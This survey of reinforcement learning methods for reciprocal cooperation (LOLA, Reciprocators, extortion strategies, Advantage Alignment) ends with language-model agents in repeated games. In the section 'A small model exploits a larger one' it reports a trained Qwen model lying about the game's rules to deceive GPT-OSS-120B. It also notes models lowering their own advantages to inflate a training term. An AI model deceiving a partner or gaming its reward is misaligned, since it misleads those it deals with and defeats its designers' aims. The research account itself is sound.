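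They also tested groups of one innovator and four imitators. In Cleanup, the larger game on which CleanUp-Lite is based, the innovator learned to clean the river regularly, the imitators joined it, and the group earned far more than a group of five selfish learners. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a bare patch never recovers. Selfish learners stripped the patches so early that the average apple was picked only a tenth of the way through the game, compared with halfway through if they had picked steadily. Groups with imitators began the same way but later learned to hold back.

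Two further tests in Cleanup suggest that reciprocity was responsible. Imitators that copied the innovator's moves but were not rewarded for matching its niceness did no better than selfish agents. When several copies of a trained innovator went on learning without imitators, they soon cleaned and earned less, so the innovator had apparently cooperated because the imitators responded to what it did, not because it had become generous.

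### A running balance of influence

The agents in Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, keep an account of who has helped whom. The influence of one player's action on another is the second player's expected reward after that action, minus its average expected reward over the actions the first player might have taken. An agent of this kind, called a Reciprocator, updates a balance B at every step:

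B_t = B_{t−1} + (partner's influence on the agent) − (agent's influence on the partner).

It also receives an extra reward of

B_{t−1} × (agent's current influence on the partner).

If the partner has done the agent more good than it has received from the agent, B is positive and the agent gains by helping. If B is negative, the agent gains by doing harm, because harm also counts as negative and the product of the two is positive.

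Zhou and colleagues based their balance on amTFT's running total of debits. But their balance compares what the partner did to the agent with the partner's usual behaviour, so it doesn't need a cooperative policy.

The formula implies that subtracting the agent's own influence helps two Reciprocators recover from an accidental defection, although the paper does not test this. If both estimate influence in the same way, their balances are exact opposites. Suppose A defects by accident and B loses 2 points. B's balance falls to −2, so B gains by punishing A. A's balance rises to +2, so A gains by helping B and has no reason to retaliate. Once B has taken back 2 points, both balances are zero. Contrite tit-for-tat recovers from its own mistakes in much the same way, whereas two amTFT agents can go on punishing each other.

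Comparing the partner with its usual behaviour also causes a problem, because a perfectly reliable cooperator gets no credit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Zhou and colleagues use, an agent gets 2 points more when its partner cooperates than when its partner defects. If the partner normally cooperates with probability p, a cooperative move therefore counts as an influence of 2(1 − p), which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 1. Zhou and colleagues observed this effect in a typical run against a selfish learner. As the learner became predictable, the extra reward faded and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. The learner then defected more, the extra reward and cooperation returned, and the cycle began again.

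Average results were still good in a version of the game that the agents could solve exactly, where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. Two selfish learners averaged −1.98 each, whereas a Reciprocator and a selfish learner averaged −1.03 and −1.06 respectively. A more elaborate method from 2022, which practises on thousands of simulated training runs, scored −0.65 against a selfish learner, which scored −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, the 2022 method scored −0.98 and the Reciprocator scored −1.06.

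When both players are Reciprocators, both receive the extra reward, which makes cooperation easier than between purely selfish agents. The designer has to give this reward enough weight that the agent isn't just an ordinary selfish learner, but not so much that it neglects its own payoff.

### Anticipating how the partner will learn

The method of Foerster and colleagues, LOLA, adds no reward. An ordinary learner treats its partner's policy as fixed when it works out how to improve its own. A LOLA agent asks how well it will do after the partner's next learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two policies, it improves

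V¹(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V²(θ₁, θ₂).

Δθ₂ is the step that a selfish partner with learning rate η would take, and it depends on θ₁ because the partner learns from how the agent treats it. Expanding this for small steps gives the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V¹ + δη(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V².

The first term after θ₁ is the ordinary policy-gradient step, with step size δ. The last term combines the effect of the partner's policy on the agent's reward with the effect of the agent's policy on the direction in which the partner learns.

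This favours reciprocity because, by Wolfe and Plotkin's calculations, a partner gains more from cooperating with a more reciprocal agent. So if the agent becomes slightly more reciprocal, the partner learns to cooperate a little more, which benefits the agent. Ordinary policy gradient does not account for this benefit.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents using exact values played in line with tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for two ordinary learners, and scored an average of −1.06 instead of −1.98. When the LOLA agents had to estimate their updates from sampled games, these figures fell to 66 per cent and −1.17. In Coins, about 80 per cent of the coins they collected were of their own colour, but they computed their updates using their partner's actual network parameters, which a real agent would seldom know.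 When they used estimated parameters instead, the share fell to about 60 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from collecting coins indiscriminately. Zhou and colleagues reported that those agents earned about 2 points per 32 steps, compared with about 8 for two Reciprocators.

LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary selfish learner, which is false when the partner uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent tries to steer the other without accounting for the other's attempts to steer it. In bargaining games, LOLA agents from separate training runs may also insist on different outcomes.

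### From extortion to cooperation

An agent that can steer its partner's learning may steer it towards an unfair outcome. LOLA earned −1.28 against an ordinary learner, which earned −1.54. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trace cooperation between agents that can steer each other's learning to extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012.

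An extortioner cooperates just enough to make cooperation its partner's best reply, while keeping the larger share. For example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent can cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after its partner exploits it, 7/26 after it exploits its partner, and never after mutual defection. A partner that always cooperates then averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. The partner still gets more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so a selfish learner learns to cooperate.

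Meulemans and colleagues found that agents trained against selfish learners became extortioners. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating. Agents that trained only with others of their own kind remained stuck in mutual defection. In a mixed group, the incentive to exploit selfish learners moved the agents from defection to extortion, and facing other extortioners then gave them an incentive to cooperate.

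This also explains when LOLA works. When two LOLA agents look only a few learning steps ahead, each one's model of its partner still resembles the actual LOLA agent, and they cooperate. When they look many steps ahead, each models the other as a naive learner it can shape, and they try to extort each other.

Their own algorithm works without access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. It runs many games in parallel with partners that keep learning, and credits each action with its effect on all the later games. In CleanUp-Lite, agents it trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more equally and zapped each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. Against selfish learners, they got the learners to do more of the cleaning.

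Even this machinery may be unnecessary. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained ordinary selfish learners with a memory of the whole game. Each played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which it faced. It therefore had to work out its partner's strategy and adapt during the game. That made it open to extortion, and the same sequence followed, ending in cooperation. Learners ended in mutual defection if they trained without the fixed strategies or knew from the start whom they faced. Plain self-play therefore fails largely because the partners lack variety. Wolfe and Plotkin found something similar in populations with different learning rates.

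### Advantage Alignment and tit-for-tat

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea behind LOLA to a simple change in ordinary policy gradient. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Ordinary policy gradient makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage, A¹, is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

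A¹_t + βγ · (Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k}A¹_k) · A²_t.

The sum in brackets measures how well things have gone for the agent recently, with older steps counting less. A²_t is the partner's advantage at the current step, and β weights the added term. The derivation assumes that the partner is more likely to choose actions with higher Q values. The agent can change these values through its own behaviour.

The sign of the added term depends on the past and on whether the current action helps the partner.

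| Recent past for the agent | Action helps the partner | Action harms the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Good | More likely | Less likely |
| Bad | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose cooperating gives the agent an advantage of −1 and its partner +2, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the partner's last move gave the agent an advantage of +2, the bracketed term is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the total is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 2 = 2.24, so the agent learns to cooperate. If the last move gave it −2, the total is −4.24 and the agent learns not to. A policy that can remember the last round will therefore move towards tit-for-tat, and Duque and colleagues found policies close to it in ten training runs.

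They also proved that the added term vanishes when the two policies already form a Nash equilibrium. The method therefore disturbs neither cooperation that is in equilibrium nor constant defection, and a designer cannot tell from the theorem which of the two training will reach.

Agents can learn to reciprocate even if they start out selfish. In a negotiation game where the players valued items differently, two trained agents first claimed everything, then moved towards letting each have the items it valued most. They still resisted a partner that always claimed everything.

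Commons Harvest, a seven-player game related to Harvest, was a harder test. Five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two exploiters. Scores were scaled so that random play gets 0 and a specially trained exploiter gets 1. The agents scored 1.63, and the best alternative scored 0.94. Duque and colleagues selected the best of ten training runs, so the score does not measure how reliably the method works.

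With more than two players, the rule can punish innocent players, as other group punishments do. The version in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) multiplies the agent's past advantages by the current advantage of every other player. If one player has exploited the agent, the added term favours actions that harm any other player. The learner in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, which relies on reputation instead, reached 99 per cent of the full-cooperation payoff, but in a population that already followed fixed rules for rewarding good reputations.

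### Three dilemmas for language models

Language models acquire tendencies from training on human text that affect how they play these games, and these tendencies vary widely between models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. People typically cooperate in 20 to 50 per cent of rounds, but each model either cooperated far more often or never cooperated. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), several models cooperated in nearly every round regardless of how much history they were given, while the cooperation rate of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, fell from 99 per cent when it was given one past round to 25 per cent when it was given 80.

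Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, posted in November of that year, asked what further reinforcement learning does to such models. They used three games of ten rounds each:

- The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The moves have the names A and B, so that a model cannot simply recall the textbook answer.
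- Split No-Comm, in which two players divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. The players state at the same time how much they want. If they ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its demand.
- Trust-and-Split, in which they divide ten coins. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the holder of the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange one message each before making their demands, and see both hands and both demands afterwards.

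In the two splitting games, players cooperate by leaving items to whoever values them more. The temptation to defect is weaker than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, two perfect cooperators average 50 points per round, and two players who always demand everything average 27.5. A player who demands everything from a perfect cooperator averages 52.5, which is 2.5 more than by cooperating. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium under the earlier Grim Trigger formula once the discount factor reaches 2.5/25 = 0.1. The threshold for Split No-Comm is about 0.24.

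Ordinary reinforcement learning still led to selfish play. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, each against itself and for its own reward. Most began the Prisoner's Dilemma fairly cooperatively, and the Qwen models briefly improved in the other games, but every model ended up earning about the payoff for mutual defection. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins. Models trained on the players' summed reward cooperated almost perfectly, but a selfish model easily exploited them, earning 50.6 to their 17.5.

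### Adapting the method to language models

Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. LOLA was not an option at that size, because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. They made two additions to Advantage Alignment. To estimate advantages, they played groups of games with identical random events and compared each game's later reward with the average of the others. They also had the model play half of its games against earlier versions of itself.

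Removing each part in turn, with three training runs per version, gave the following payoffs against a copy.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without grouped games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The alignment term was necessary in every game. Earlier versions of the same model evidently did not provide the kind of variety that let ordinary learners cooperate in Weis and colleagues' experiments.

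### How the trained models treat their partners

The main experiment used eight training runs. Lerer and Peysakhovich's three scores, calculated from its average payoffs, are as follows.

| Strategy and game | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate, Split No-Comm | about 127.5 | −14.2 | −14.2 |
| Advantage Alignment, Split No-Comm | 109.8 | −0.5 | 16.2 |
| Trained cooperator, Trust-and-Split | 49.9 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
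| Advantage Alignment, Trust-and-Split | 41.6 | −1.3 | 7.1 |

The trained models lose almost nothing to a defector, and their partners do better by cooperating than by defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperate in the first round, and a defector can exploit them only in that round.

In sample games, the models return to cooperation. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, the model answered a defection by defecting in round 3, then cooperated again in rounds 4 and 5, after its partner had done so. In Split No-Comm, it punished a round 2 defection with greedy demands in rounds 3 and 4. In Trust-and-Split, it made a greedy demand in round 7 and was cooperating again by round 9. These individual examples do not show how long punishment usually lasts.

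The averages combine training runs with different outcomes. In each splitting game, two of the eight runs produced agents that were always greedy. If those two earned the defectors' payoff, the other six averaged about 119 against a copy of themselves in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, which is 93 per cent of what perfect cooperators would earn in each game.

The failed runs may also partly explain an unwelcome result, that the trained models outscored unconditional cooperators. The models averaged 134 points to their partners' 103 in Split No-Comm, and 45 to 37 in Trust-and-Split. If the two failed runs treated cooperators as ordinary defectors do, the other six averaged about 131 to 114 in the first game and split the gains almost evenly in the second. So even the successful models seem to have taken some advantage of partners that never retaliate, at least in Split No-Comm. The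 alignment term doesn't prevent this, because a partner that cooperates unconditionally gives the model no reason to hold back.

Prompting alone did not replace the training. Piche and colleagues told the untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperation and defection meant in each game. The model played tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the other two games.

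### A small model exploits a larger one

Piche and colleagues also trained a selfish Qwen-2.5-7B against a fixed partner, GPT-OSS-120B, in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, the much smaller model began to exploit its partner, and the gap in their rewards kept growing. One way it did this was by misstating the rules. Holding scissors against rock, it wrote that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and its written reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not whether the claim was true.

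The same thing happened with GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though in a single run. Both partners were 2025 models set to low reasoning effort, so more capable models might not believe the same claim. The danger does not depend on malice, since the small model was rewarded only for its own coins and lying earned it more of them.

When Piche and colleagues replaced the fixed partner with their Advantage Alignment models, the selfish learner found no such exploit and learned to cooperate. Reciprocity that emerges from training can therefore teach a selfish learner to cooperate, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's fixed amTFT agent had done in Coins. The language-model agents in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) guided other learners towards mutual benefit in some games, but towards outcomes that favoured the agents themselves in others.

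### A written rule or a trained policy

The designer of an amTFT agent can prove that, under certain assumptions, cooperation is a selfish partner's best reply. No comparable proof covers the trained language models, which Piche and colleagues tested against greedy and learning partners without giving a worst-case guarantee. The difference is smaller in practice because the amTFT proof assumes exact values, so designers of either kind of agent have to rely on tests.

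A trained policy's punishments are harder to explain than those of an amTFT agent, which can report the action it counted as a defection, the debit, the running total and the number of punishing steps left. A partner with the same policies and simulator could check the calculation. A trained network stores no such record. A language model can give reasons in words, but the partner cannot verify that those reasons caused the punishment.

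Leniency is also harder to adjust in Advantage Alignment than in amTFT, where a designer who finds that observations are noisier than expected can raise the threshold in a minute. Advantage Alignment has no equivalent setting. Piche and colleagues found that the models stayed greedy when β was too small. When β was too large, they learned to lower their own advantages to increase the alignment term. Changing how quickly a model forgives would mean retraining it, and each Trust-and-Split run took about 48 hours on one high-end processor. Players in these three games also see every demand accurately, so the games do not test how the models respond to false alarms.

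Training is useful where a hand-written rule lacks the information it needs. Eccles and colleagues name three such cases. There may be no usable simulator, so the agent cannot estimate debits with rollouts. The highest total reward may require one player to clean while another picks apples, without determining who should do which. Cooperation may also be a matter of degree. Conversation adds another difficulty because a designer would have to decide in advance what value to assign to a misleading message. The trained models learned to respond to messages and demands together. They needed their partners' rewards during training, but during play they saw only what any player sees.

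The two approaches can also be combined. Eccles and colleagues suggest pairing a learned measure of niceness with a switch between two distinct policies, which would keep amTFT's clear response without needing its simulator. Morri and colleagues have since built something close to this with RQA for two players, which uses a learned estimate of harm and a written rule for punishment.
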